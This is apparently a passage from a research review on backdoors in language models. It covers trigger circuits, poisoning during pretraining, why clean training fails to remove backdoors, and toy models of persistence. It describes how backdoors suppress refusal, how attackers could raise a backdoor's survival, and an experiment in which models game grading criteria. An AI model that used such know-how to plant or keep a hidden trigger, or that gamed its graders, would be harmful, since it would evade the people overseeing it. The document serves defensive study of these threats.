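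From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal mostly stays in the residual stream. No MLP in these layers contributes positively. The attention heads in layer 17 have an average recovery of 22%, but this varies so much between prompts that their role is unclear. The MLP in the last layer then converts the signal into higher scores for French words, with a recovery of about 62%.

Between layers 17 and 26, the probes classify the triggered text as English, although disrupting the last position in those layers still stops the switch to French. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in a direction orthogonal (at right angles) to the one that ordinarily separates French from English. Their own checks don't fully support this. When they calculated the ordinary French direction from individual pairs of sentences, different pairs gave different directions in layers 16 to 29, so there was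 no stable direction for the signal to be orthogonal to.

The probes may have missed the trigger simply because they learned to recognise French text, and a triggered prompt contains only English and three Latin words. "English" reasonably describes what the model has read so far, even if it is about to write French. A useful control would be an English prompt that asks for a French translation. If the probes also classified that prompt as English until the last layers, their failure to detect the trigger would be weak evidence about backdoors in particular.

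A defender who looked for signs of French in the middle layers would have missed this trigger. Disrupting the last position at any layer stops the switch almost completely, but it isn't a good remedy. That position also carries everything else the model needs to choose its next word, so disrupting it can produce nonsense. Kulumba and colleagues did not measure how much the disruption damages the model's ordinary French.

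Random noise can distort the recovery figures, because in six of ten inspected cases it made the model produce broken text instead of normal English. Repeating the main measurements with common English words in place of the noise changed the results by only about three percentage points from layer 7 onwards. At layer 3, however, recovery was 47% with words and 1% with noise, so exactly where the trigger takes shape is less certain than the rest of the circuit.

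### Heads shared with ordinary language

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked whether the trigger uses the parts the model already had for choosing its output language. They studied the 1-, 8- and 24-billion-parameter *Gaperon* models and made two lists of attention heads for each language. The first list had the ten heads that responded most to the real trigger compared with fake Latin phrases of the same length, and the second had the ten that responded most to preceding text in French or German compared with English.

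The reported overlap is a Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. The values ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the lists shared five heads for French and six for German. Two random lists of ten from that model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average.

Exceeding chance is a weak test, though, because both lists rank heads by how much they raise the probability of the same thing, the first token of a French or German continuation. Heads close to the output that help produce French words could appear on both lists whatever earlier computation led the model to write French. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the most prominent shared heads for French are in layers 27 and 30 of 32. The overlap is good evidence that the trigger and ordinary French use the same components near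 the output, but much weaker evidence about the earlier steps.

The two accounts agree on where the trigger first takes shape, which Lasnier and colleagues found to be between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, or roughly layers 3 to 8 of a 32-layer model. They also agree that the trigger eventually relies on the model's existing ability to write French. They differ in emphasis and partly in evidence. Kulumba and colleagues found a signal in the middle layers that doesn't look like French and a last step dominated by one MLP, whereas Lasnier and colleagues emphasise late attention heads. One study used noise as its comparison and the other used fake triggers. The results are compatible if the trigger has its own detector and signal, and joins the ordinary route to French only near the output.

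The choice of layer therefore matters to a defender. Deleting the shared parts should damage ordinary language, and removing the overlapping heads did make the model worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and after ordinary German. Removing them had no significant effect for French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have made French a kind of default. But if a model can write French without those heads, deleting them is also unlikely to stop the French trigger. A better target would be the part of the circuit that only the trigger uses, if a defender could find it.

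Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into a large number of features, few of which are active at once, to look for features that responded to the trigger but not to ordinary text or requests for translation. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, they found features that detected the trigger almost perfectly in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Only the residual-stream features also had much control over the output. Switching off a selected group of them reduced the rate of French output after the trigger from 82% to 3%. In the last layer, the same operation failed to reduce the rate, which went from 71% to 77%.

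Antoun and colleagues also did the reverse, adding single features to ordinary English prompts. At layer 22, where the language probes detect only English, adding one feature made the model continue in French 54% of the time. So the middle layers do contain a direction that leads to French, and the probes were testing for the wrong thing. For German, adding a feature almost never worked, although removing features did stop the trigger. Unlike a real defender, the researchers knew the trigger and put extra examples of it in the autoencoders' training data. Autoencoders trained without the trigger still found features that could switch the language, but generally not the ones through which the trigger works.

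The same five researchers wrote all three papers, and they studied one family of models with harmless triggers. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) still cites the shared heads as a possible reason why backdoors in general are hard to remove. Sharing explains why deleting whole components is risky. It explains less well why clean training fails, because training can adjust the detector in the early layers without changing the model's French. A more likely obstacle is that clean data never contains the trigger.

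### Harmful backdoors and comparisons with a clean model

A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests must have a different final effect inside the model from one that switches its language. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) examined such a backdoor, whose trigger is a word in the model's own previous reply. The researchers compared conversations that differed only in that word and ended with the same harmful request. The trigger consistently lowered activations along the refusal direction, a direction in the residual stream associated with declining to answer. This backdoor therefore seems to work by weakening a signal that safety training had strengthened. In that respect it resembles the language trigger, which also acts on mechanisms the model already has. The measurement doesn't show how the model detects the word or how detecting it lowers those activations.

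In April 2024, Anthropic reported that linear probes could predict when the models from *Sleeper Agents* were about to misbehave. The researchers trained the probes without information about the trigger or the hidden behaviour, using generic pairs such as the answers "yes" and "no" to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probes separated misbehaviour from normal behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour would score higher than a randomly chosen normal case more than 99% of the time. Probes worked much better here than on the French trigger. This could be because the hidden behaviour was harmful, so a general idea of danger might have been relevant to it, because the researchers had planted it by fine-tuning with a high concentration of examples, or both.

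Another approach is to subtract the activations of a clean model from those of its backdoored copy. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt mentioned a certain year. Sparse autoencoders trained on the differences learned features that were active only on triggered prompts. Autoencoders trained on both models' activations side by side mostly failed to learn any.

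The main score in that study, 0.40, is the highest the test allows. A fifth of the test prompts were triggered, and a feature counted as active only on its top 5% of prompts, so even a perfect feature could flag only a quarter of the triggered prompts. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, the combined score is 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.40. The result shows that the strongest differences between the models occur on triggered prompts, but not that the features cause the insecure code, since they may only detect the year.

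This method needs a copy of the model from before it learned the backdoor, and no clean copy exists if it learned the backdoor in pretraining. Subtracting the pretrained model from the finished assistant would show only what post-training changed, because both models would contain the backdoor. That could still be useful for measuring how much post-training altered the model's response to the trigger.

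### The wrapper account of fine-tuning

The best-known evidence that fine-tuning leaves old abilities intact comes from small models. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses tasks simple enough that the researchers knew exactly what each model had learned. They compiled some models directly from a short program and trained others on strings generated by an artificial grammar.

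In the main task, a model learned in pretraining to count certain letters, mostly the letter a. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned it to count the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by adding 1 to its old count of a. If f(x) is that old count, the shortcut is g(f(x)) = f(x) + 1. They call g a wrapper, meaning a small change added to an ability that is otherwise still there. A model that relies on this shortcut fails on strings that don't follow the pattern, and models that had rarely practised counting b in pretraining did fail in this way.

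Two experiments tested for the wrapper. The first identified the neurons whose removal most improved performance on the old task. When fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 of them was enough for the model to count a's again, and it got worse at the new task. Removing a few neurons can't teach a model to count, so the old ability must have survived fine-tuning. In the second experiment, linear probes could usually still read the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's middle layers.

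Retraining the model on the old task also restored the ability quickly. Models that had practised counting b in pretraining needed 100 to 1,000 training steps. Models that had hardly seen b counted needed about 3,000, compared with 4,500 for a model that had never learned to count a. That is faster than learning from scratch, but it isn't the near-instant revival that people often associate with this work.

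A test with children's stories is closer to safety training. The researchers trained small language models to write stories with features such as a plot twist, fine-tuned them in several ways to stop writing twists, and then trained them to write twists again. Only one of the fine-tuning methods had brought the rate of twists down to that of a model that never saw them in pretraining. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for that method.

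| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The models that had once written twists relearned them faster than the comparison models, as purified image classifiers did with their backdoors. But nearly all the published percentages are close to multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each may come from only 16 stories. If so, after 30 steps the models that had learned twists before wrote nine or seven stories with twists, compared with five for the comparison models. The training loss (a measure of prediction error) is stronger evidence of faster relearning. It fell within 30 to 300 steps in the models that had learned twists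 before, and never reached the same level in the comparison models.

Fine-tuning didn't always leave the old ability intact. Raising the learning rate from a hundredth to a tenth of the pretraining rate sometimes made it harder to recover the old count with probes. In the compiled models, the higher rate could change which letters the attention heads responded to, provided the data offered no shortcut. Jain and colleagues therefore show that fine-tuning at a low learning rate tends to build on the model's existing abilities, especially when this is an easy way to do the new task, but they don't show that fine-tuning can never change those abilities themselves.

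The wrapper account fits some backdoors better than others. If preference training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, it may suppress a jailbreak backdoor by adding a refusal on top and leaving the backdoor underneath. In the agents that Hu and colleagues studied, the backdoor still worked after post-training, so there was no suppression to explain. A backdoor is a rare association learned from a small share of the data, whereas counting and plot twists were skills that the models had practised many times. These experiments can't show whether rare associations survive fine-tuning equally well.

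### How deep safety training goes

Researchers often call safety training shallow, but they use the word in two senses. One refers to the position of a token in the response, and the other to how much of the model's internal processing has changed.

A safety-trained model's next-token probabilities differ greatly from those of the pretrained model it came from over the first few tokens of a response, and very little after that. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a theorem for why SFT and DPO would have this effect. Given the first words of a refusal, even the pretrained model can predict the rest fairly well, so training has little error left to correct. The first update barely changes the predictions for later tokens, so the next update has little to correct there either. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) likewise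 attributes the effect to a training signal that is concentrated at the beginning of the response and fades along it.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) avoids this kind of shallowness by training a model to assess a request and commit to a decision before it answers. The resulting model differs from the pretrained one throughout the response.

The finding that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response also has only limited relevance to backdoors. The *Gaperon* trigger changes the first word after it, and a jailbreak backdoor has to prevent a refusal in the first few words, so on this evidence alone such backdoors ought to be easy to disturb. A harmful command in the middle of an agent's output would be harder to disturb. This pattern may help explain why preference training can stop a jailbreak backdoor while other hidden behaviours survive, but the backdoor experiments differed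 in too many other ways to confirm it.

Studies of the second kind of depth have mixed results. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions. Post-training did not change where the models stored factual knowledge, and a direction that separates true statements from false ones stayed almost the same. The refusal direction changed more. The pretrained model's refusal direction had only a limited effect when transferred to the post-trained model, so post-training had done more than strengthen an existing signal.

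If a backdoor is stored like a fact, as Hu and colleagues suggest for the rules they hid in prose, it would be in the part of the model that changes least. But a jailbreak backdoor learned in pretraining has to prevent refusals that may partly rely on a direction that doesn't exist yet, which might be another reason why Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak backdoor had no effect after safety training. Both ideas are speculative because Du did not study backdoored models.

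*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) also found that the effects of safety fine-tuning were not confined to the end of the network. Fine-tuning involved several directions, which took on a stable meaning in the early layers and kept growing stronger after layer 15. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues against reading too much into either kind of result. It says that some refusal behaviour may be modular in some models, but that the evidence does not establish that post-training affects only style or leaves the core reasoning circuits unchanged.

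Later training can also suppress safety training. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) studied models that had become less safe after further training for reasoning or medicine. The researchers restored much of the safe behaviour, and as they did, one reasoning model's activations moved closer to those associated with its original safety mechanism. Later training can evidently mask earlier behaviour, good or bad, without erasing it.

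### Before and after safety training

Even if the trigger has its own pathway and fine-tuning changes little, the pathway may not survive. Fine-tuning that changes only a small part of a model could still change the part that detects the trigger. In the *Gaperon* circuit, disrupting a single position is enough to stop the switch. A pathway can also survive safety training that makes deep changes, if those changes are elsewhere in the model.

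No published study seems to have mapped a language model's pretraining backdoor, applied ordinary safety training and then mapped it again. Hu and colleagues followed their backdoor through every stage of training, but they measured its attack success rate rather than changes inside the model. The three studies of the *Gaperon* triggers each examined a model at one point in its training. The backdoor existence coefficient compares activations before and after purification, and the same research includes images of the last four convolutional layers, in which the same backdoor neurons still stand out after a defence. However, that research used image models and defences designed to remove backdoors.

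The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a near-counterexample. Cao and colleagues planted backdoors that undid a model's safety training, then repeated the safety training. Some of the backdoors were nearly useless after one round, while others survived several. In the ones that failed, the model's middle layers responded to a harmful request much the same way with or without the trigger. According to the survey, training the model to refuse ordinary harmful requests therefore also overwrote the backdoor's pathway. The experiments used Llama-2-chat and GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the internal explanation presumably rests on Llama-2-chat, since only its weights are public. These backdoors also came from fine-tuning, but they show that safety training can change a trigger's pathway even when it never includes the trigger.

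Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, measured changes inside language models while they removed backdoors on purpose. They worked with six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and *Gaperon* families, each with up to eight harmless backdoors. To remove one, they trained the model on web text in which 1% of the passages contained the trigger followed by a normal continuation. For every attention head and MLP, they then calculated how far its activations on triggered text had moved. If d(A,c) is the average movement of component c in training run A, the distance between two runs is

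the sum over all components of |d(A,c) − d(B,c)|.

A backdoor usually stopped working once the movement came close enough to the movement caused by its own targeted removal. The rank correlation between the attack success rate and the distance between these two movements was 0.72 in Gaperon-8B and averaged 0.93 in the larger Llama model. Part of this correlation is expected, because the researchers measured the same runs at successive steps, and both quantities tend to fall as a successful run goes on. The distance also ignores direction, so two runs could move the same head equally far in opposite directions and still count as identical.

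The control run is more relevant to safety training. The researchers trained the same backdoored model on similar web text without any triggers, and the attack success rates did not change. This was a short test, since a removal run lasted 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens, and the text had nothing to do with refusals. Still, it shows that training on clean text can leave backdoors working even when the same text with 1% triggered passages removes them.

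For a proper comparison, researchers could give the pretrained and fine-tuned *Gaperon* models the same triggered prompts and check whether the signal still reaches the last position in the middle layers. If the fine-tuned model no longer switched to French, they could copy the pretrained model's residual stream into it at that position and those layers. If the model then switched to French, the later part of the pathway would still be working, and fine-tuning would have broken the detector. If copying had no effect but the fine-tuned model's own signal was still there, the detector would have survived and the break would be nearer the output.

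## Mathematical explanations of why clean training leaves a backdoor in place

The simplest mathematical explanation for why backdoors persist is that clean data never contains the trigger, so training on it does not directly push the model to change its response to the trigger. A toy model with two adjustable numbers, using values invented for illustration, shows how a backdoor can seem to disappear under clean training and then come back.

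### A model with two numbers

Let p be the probability of the hidden behaviour. It is easier to work with the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 at an even chance and negative when the behaviour is unlikely. Suppose that

log-odds = b + v·t,

where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent. The number b is the model's general tendency to misbehave, and v is what the trigger adds. After poisoning, let b = −3 and v = 8.

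Each clean example shows good behaviour without the trigger. The usual training loss for such an example is log(1 + e^(b + v·t)), where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. Its slope is p with respect to b and p·t with respect to v, where p is the model's probability of bad behaviour. Since t = 0 in all the clean data, the slope for v is exactly zero, so clean training can only lower b and will never change v, however long it runs.

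| Stage | b | v | Chance without the trigger | Chance with the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After poisoning | −3 | 8 | 4.7% | 99.3% |
| After clean tuning | −12 | 8 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |
| After later tuning | −6 | 8 | 0.25% | 88% |

After clean tuning, the attack success rate (ASR) is 1.8% and the backdoor looks almost gone, but v is still 8, so the tuning has only suppressed it. Later tuning might raise b for an innocent reason, such as teaching an agent to send files over the network as part of its job. The trigger would then work 88% of the time. A developer who tested only ordinary inputs would see the behaviour in 0.25% of cases, far less often than at the start, and might conclude that the model was safer than ever.

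Plain gradient descent takes a long time to bring b down to −12, because each step lowers b by the learning rate times p, and p shrinks as b falls. With a learning rate of 1, it takes about 3,000 steps to reach b = −8, where the trigger has an even chance of working, and about 163,000 to reach −12. The log-odds with the trigger therefore fall roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they continued training Pythia on clean text, although they measured the ASR itself, and on a far more complicated model than this one.

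Most language-model training also uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, even when the data produces no gradient for it. Weight decay would eventually erase v, but too slowly for fine-tuning to do it. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay strength of 0.1, each step multiplies v by 1 − 0.000001, so halving it takes about 693,000 steps (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.000001). Pretraining uses higher learning rates. At 0.0003, the same decay strength would halve v in about 23,000 steps, so a long stretch of further pretraining on clean text could erase it.

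Zhan and colleagues gave their coding agents 3,000 SFT updates at a learning rate of 0.00005. Over that many updates, weight decay with a strength of 0.1 would reduce v from 8 to about 7.9. Their RL stage used no weight decay. The trigger's success rate in their models fell from 100% to between 7% and 20% during SFT, so something other than weight decay must have weakened the backdoor.

### Shared weights

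One likely cause is that a real network has no separate v. The trigger consists of ordinary tokens, and the weights that process them also process clean text. In the *Gaperon* models, for example, the language-switching triggers use some of the same attention heads as ordinary French and German. Training those weights on clean text can accidentally change the response to the trigger.

The toy model extends easily to this case. Let φ(x) be a list of numbers describing an input, and let the log-odds be the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its own weight. One step on a clean example then changes the log-odds for a triggered input by

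−η p φ(clean)·φ(triggered),

where η is the learning rate and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In the two-number model, φ is (1, 0) for clean inputs and (1, 1) for triggered ones, so the overlap is 1, all of it through b. In a larger network the overlap could be big, close to zero or even negative, in which case clean training would make the trigger work better. The lists also change during training, because a network learns its own description of its inputs.

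Because clean data doesn't contain the trigger, no example directly trains the model to stop responding to it. The backdoor still isn't guaranteed to survive, since its fate depends on the side effects of learning other things.

Zhan and colleagues tried to measure those side effects. They define the backdoor loss, L_bd, as the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the attacker's command when the trigger is present. A low loss means a strong backdoor. Let G_bd be the gradient of this loss, the list of its slopes with respect to every weight, and let G_cl be the gradient of the ordinary loss on clean data. One clean step changes the weights by −η G_cl. For a small step, the change in any loss is roughly its gradient multiplied by the change in the weights, so

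new L_bd ≈ old L_bd − η G_bd·G_cl.

If the clean and backdoor gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive and the clean step lowers the backdoor loss, which strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposing directions, the step weakens the backdoor. If they are at right angles, the step doesn't change the backdoor loss to first order.

From this equation the researchers take two quantities that they can measure before clean training starts:

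strength: S = −log(L_bd + ε)

compatibility: C = G_bd·G_cl / ‖G_bd‖

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents taking the logarithm of zero, and ‖G_bd‖ is the length of the backdoor gradient. Compatibility is the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient. For the toy model after poisoning, S is about 5.0, almost the same as the triggered log-odds, and C is about −0.03.

The real backdoors were much stronger than the toy one. Before clean training, S was 9.5 in the 3-billion-parameter model, 10.9 in the 7-billion one and 10.0 in the 30-billion one. A strength of 10.9 corresponds to a probability of about 99.998% for the attacker's command. Compatibility was −0.121, −0.079 and −0.135, so the formula correctly predicts that clean training would at first weaken all three. The 7-billion-parameter model had the highest value on both measures and kept the most of its backdoor. But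 three models are too few to show which measure mattered more, or whether the agreement is due to chance.

A larger comparison by Zhan and colleagues gives better evidence. They prepared many variants of one backdoored model and put each through the same SFT at least twice. Among variants with compatibility close to zero (between −0.009 and 0.008), the weakest backdoors had an ASR of 23% after SFT and the strongest up to 95%. They then compared variants of nearly equal strength, with S around 12.9 in one group and 14.6 in another. In both groups, backdoors with higher compatibility generally survived better, though not at every point. An attacker who controls a model's weights before release can raise both strength and compatibility.

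The formula is much less reliable as a description of a whole training run, because it covers one small step. SFT took 3,000 steps, and both gradients kept changing throughout. When compatibility is near zero, the formula predicts that a clean step will barely affect the backdoor, but in the researchers' own results, the weakest of those variants ended at 23%. Most of that drop must have come from later steps or from effects that a first-order formula leaves out.

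The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent. Developers usually train language models with optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale each weight's update according to the size of its recent gradients. A weight with a tiny but steady gradient can therefore move about as far as one with a large gradient. A weight with no gradient still doesn't move, apart from weight decay, so the toy model's conclusion about v holds. But in a network with shared weights, a slight overlap between clean text and the trigger could weaken the backdoor more than one would expect from the raw gradients.

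The comparison of variants also has problems. Zhan and colleagues could hold one quantity only roughly constant while changing the other, and they used their earlier division of the data, in which some examples overlapped. They acknowledge that the independent effect of each factor is unresolved and that the analysis doesn't extend to RL.

Nobody seems to have measured strength and compatibility in a model poisoned during pretraining, but Hu and colleagues' results put an upper limit on strength. After SFT, their 4-billion-parameter agent with the natural trigger gave the attacker's command in 48.7% of attempts. That success rate implies a backdoor loss of at least about 0.72, and therefore a strength of at most about 0.3, compared with about 10 in the coding agents. Yet DPO and RL left the success rate almost unchanged. A backdoor therefore doesn't need great initial strength to survive,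 at least through stages as mild as those. Gradients that hardly overlap, or small updates, would explain the result better.

### The path between two sets of weights

A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of a model's weights. Min and colleagues looked further by mixing the weights of a backdoored image classifier with those of its purified version. Let W₀ be the backdoored weights and W₁ the purified ones. Each mixture is

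W(t) = (1 − t)·W₀ + t·W₁,

so t = 0 gives the backdoored model and t = 1 the purified one. (This t has nothing to do with the t in the toy model.) The researchers tested the ASR at points along the line. The technique comes from work on linear mode connectivity, which asks whether two trained networks can be joined by a straight line of weights without the error rising on the way. If they can, they are said to lie in the same basin of the loss.

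For most methods, the attack success rate (ASR) climbed back above 20% by about halfway from the purified weights to the backdoored ones. With exact purification, which fine-tunes on real triggers paired with correct answers, the ASR stayed at or below 2% until more than 80% of the weight mixture came from the backdoored model. This is the paper's evidence that the other methods stop too early, at weights close enough to the backdoored ones for a little retraining to make the trigger work again.

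The toy model behaves in a similar way. Its suppressed version has b = −12 and its original version has b = −3, so an equal mixture has b = −7.5 and the trigger works 62% of the time. The attack success rate passes 20% when the original version contributes only 29% of the weight. The hidden behaviour returns at such a small share because the two versions have the same v and differ only in b.

A late return is harder to interpret. In a linear model, the triggered log-odds along the path are a weighted average of the values at the two ends. For the ASR to stay at 2% with 80% of the weight on the original toy model, the log-odds at the purified end would have to be about −39, so low that the trigger would almost never produce the hidden behaviour there. Real networks aren't linear, so the exact number means little. But the calculation shows that a learned opposite response to the trigger, which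 already complicated the relearning tests, could also explain the late return.

The position t is also a fraction of the path rather than a distance. If one method moves the weights twice as far as another, a tenth of its path is twice as long. The curves therefore reflect both how far purification moved the model and in what direction.

Min and colleagues also say that backdoored and purified models lie in different basins, because the backdoor error (the share of triggered pictures on which the attack fails) rises sharply along the line between them. But the error has to rise somewhere, since it is near zero for the backdoored model and near 100% for the purified one. Separate basins would normally require a hump in the middle, where mixtures of the two models do worse than either model alone. The useful finding is where the rise occurs. A second comparison is easier to interpret. When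 the researchers mixed exactly purified models with models purified by other methods, the attack failed all along the line between them. This suggests that all the methods moved the models in broadly compatible directions, and that exact purification moved them further.

The same test would be easy to run on a language model whose trigger had stopped working after ordinary SFT, since it needs only the weights from before and after SFT. If the trigger started working again early on the line from the later weights back to the earlier ones, that would suggest SFT had suppressed the backdoor, although it would not show which weights were responsible.

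### Clean data mixed in with the poison

So far the clean data has come after the poison. In pretraining the two are mixed from the start, and clean data can then help create a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this first with a harmless trait. The researchers instructed one model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers, which contained no German, for a user with a particular first name. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists, written for other users by a model without the instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the name, and never otherwise. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

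A weaker version of the effect appeared with harmful behaviour. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming the criteria for simple tasks, under an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading. Developers sometimes add such an instruction, called an inoculation prompt, in the hope that the model will connect the bad behaviour with the instruction and behave well without it. When all 970 training examples were of this kind, 6.7% of the answers to unrelated questions under the same instruction were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people's interests, compared with 4.3% before any fine-tuning. When clean examples replaced four-fifths of the poisoned ones, leaving only 194, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction, it was 4.5%.

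The proposed explanation is a small regression. Every poisoned example contains both a task (continuing a list of numbers, say) and the trigger, so either could be the reason for the trait. Let b_task and b_trig be the shares of the trait that the model attributes to each. Training tries to make them add up to 1 on the n_p poisoned examples and to keep b_task at 0 on the n_c clean ones, which contain the task without the trigger. There is also a penalty for changing the model, a·b_task² + c·b_trig². Clarke and colleagues assume that c is much larger than a, because a name is a small part of the input and the model would have to change its weights more to make the name matter. The total to be minimized is

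n_p(1 − b_task − b_trig)² + q·n_c·b_task² + a·b_task² + c·b_trig²,

where q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The solution gives the trigger a share of

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

When all the training examples are poisoned, a language model can fit them most easily by linking the trait to the task, and it links almost none of the trait to the trigger. Clean examples of the same task show the task without the trait, which makes the link to the task harder to fit and shifts the trait to the trigger. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives L, the trigger's share of the trait, a value of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 76%. L isn't a response rate, and the researchers chose the constants for illustration rather than measuring them, so only the shape of the curve counts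 as a prediction.

Several results fit that pattern. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instruction data (q near 0) reduced German answers to 0%. In the misalignment experiment, the closest clean data gave 15.7%, while four common instruction datasets gave between 6.0% and 9.7%. Activations inside the German-speaking models also fit the pattern. Training on poisoned lists alone shifted them slightly towards German for every name, as if the model had associated German with the task. After training on the mixture, the shift was large for the trigger name and almost at right angles to the German direction for the other names.

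Other results don't fit the formula. With 50,000 or more poisoned lists, one model learned the trait without any clean data, which should not happen under the formula. The choice of optimizer also mattered a great deal, but the regression doesn't include one. A dataset of risky financial advice made a model misaligned even without clean examples, so the contrast with clean data wasn't needed there. Clarke and colleagues call their account a simplified hypothesis, and they did not test pretraining.

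For pretraining, the formula suggests that L depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the corpus. A very large corpus usually contains so much clean text resembling the poison that n_c is huge and the last term is negligible, which leaves only c/n_p. This matches Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 poisoned documents worked about equally well in corpora of very different sizes. The match may be a coincidence, since their poison was of a different kind and nobody has estimated c for a pretraining run. The formula also has a limit. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, adding more clean data lowered the success rate once batches averaged less than one poisoned example.

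This account explains how a backdoor forms, but not how it survives. If the model trains on clean examples only after the poisoned ones, the clean examples can still lower b_task, but nothing in the data raises b_trig. Clean post-training should therefore not create a backdoor in this way. It would leave the trigger's share unchanged from pretraining, as in the toy model.

### A network that gradient descent cannot change

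*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to make a much stronger claim about persistence. In its scenario, a company pays someone else to train a classifier. The dishonest trainer adds a second circuit that runs alongside the normal one and checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature. If it does, the classifier gives whatever answer the attacker wants. Nobody can feasibly produce such an input without the secret key, so the company's data will not contain one by chance.

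When the company fine-tunes the classifier, the signature circuit outputs "no" on every example. If its last unit is a threshold or a ReLU (a unit that outputs zero for any negative input), a small change to the weights inside the circuit doesn't alter that "no", so the gradient for those weights is zero. These weights behave like v in the toy model, except that here the attacker has built the separation between trigger and clean data into the network.

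Goldwasser and colleagues call a network persistent with respect to a loss if the gradient of that loss is zero at the network's current weights. They prove more generally that any network of threshold units can be converted into a persistent one that computes exactly the same function, is about three times as large and has one extra layer. The conversion places three copies of the network side by side and takes a majority vote of their outputs. Changing a single weight in one copy can affect only that copy, which the other two outvote. Small changes to the weights of the vote don't change the output either, because the three copies always agree. The gradient is therefore zero for every weight and every input, so gradient descent never changes the weights.

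The proof is correct but has little bearing on ordinary fine-tuning, because it covers every possible training example. Exact purification with the real trigger would not change a network built this way, but the network would also fail to learn the task it was being fine-tuned for, which the developer would soon notice. The signature circuit is the more realistic danger, since the rest of the classifier could still learn normally.

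Neither construction describes pretraining poison well. Both require an attacker who designs the network and sets its weights, but someone who plants text on the web controls only a little of the data. The weights that make up a pretraining backdoor must have had useful gradients at some point, or the model could not have learned it. Modern language models also have few hard thresholds, and their attention layers and most of their other units respond smoothly, so a small change in the weights usually changes the output a little. The assumption that the developer's data lacks the trigger does carry over. But that gives a gradient of exactly zero only if the trigger has its own separate circuit, and the erosion of the coding agents' backdoors shows that fine-tuning can reach the relevant weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their other backdoors, which are undetectable even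 to someone who inspects all the weights, could also survive gradient descent.

### The elasticity argument

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general theory of fine-tuning in which a language model behaves like a spring. Alignment training stretches the model away from what it learned in pretraining, and almost any later disturbance lets it snap back. If the theory is right, a backdoor learned in pretraining might survive safety training because whatever a model learns in pretraining tends to survive.

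The argument starts from the equivalence between prediction and compression: the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store it. Ji and colleagues treat a trained model as a program that compresses three datasets together. D₁ is the large pretraining set, D₂ the small alignment set, and D₃ a still smaller set that stands for later fine-tuning. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by that of D₂, and l the size of D₃ divided by that of D₂. Their theorem concerns γ₁ and γ₂, the normalized compression rates for the first two datasets. As l grows,

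dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl),

which means that the rate for the alignment data changes about k times as fast as the rate for the pretraining data. Since k can be in the thousands or more, Ji and colleagues conclude that a little fine-tuning damages alignment far more than it damages what the model learned in pretraining. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer spring further. The size of a dataset plays the part of the stiffness.

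Read literally, the paper's theorem implies the opposite of what the researchers conclude. The paper defines the normalized rate as a constant minus the ordinary compression rate. Since a lower ordinary rate means better compression, so does a higher normalized rate. Under the theorem, whose proof uses the same definition, both normalized rates rise as D₃ grows, which means that further fine-tuning improves the fit to the alignment data. The researchers avoid this contradiction only by describing a lower normalized rate as better, which their formula does not support. The theorem therefore gives little reason to believe that alignment wears off first, whatever the experiments show.

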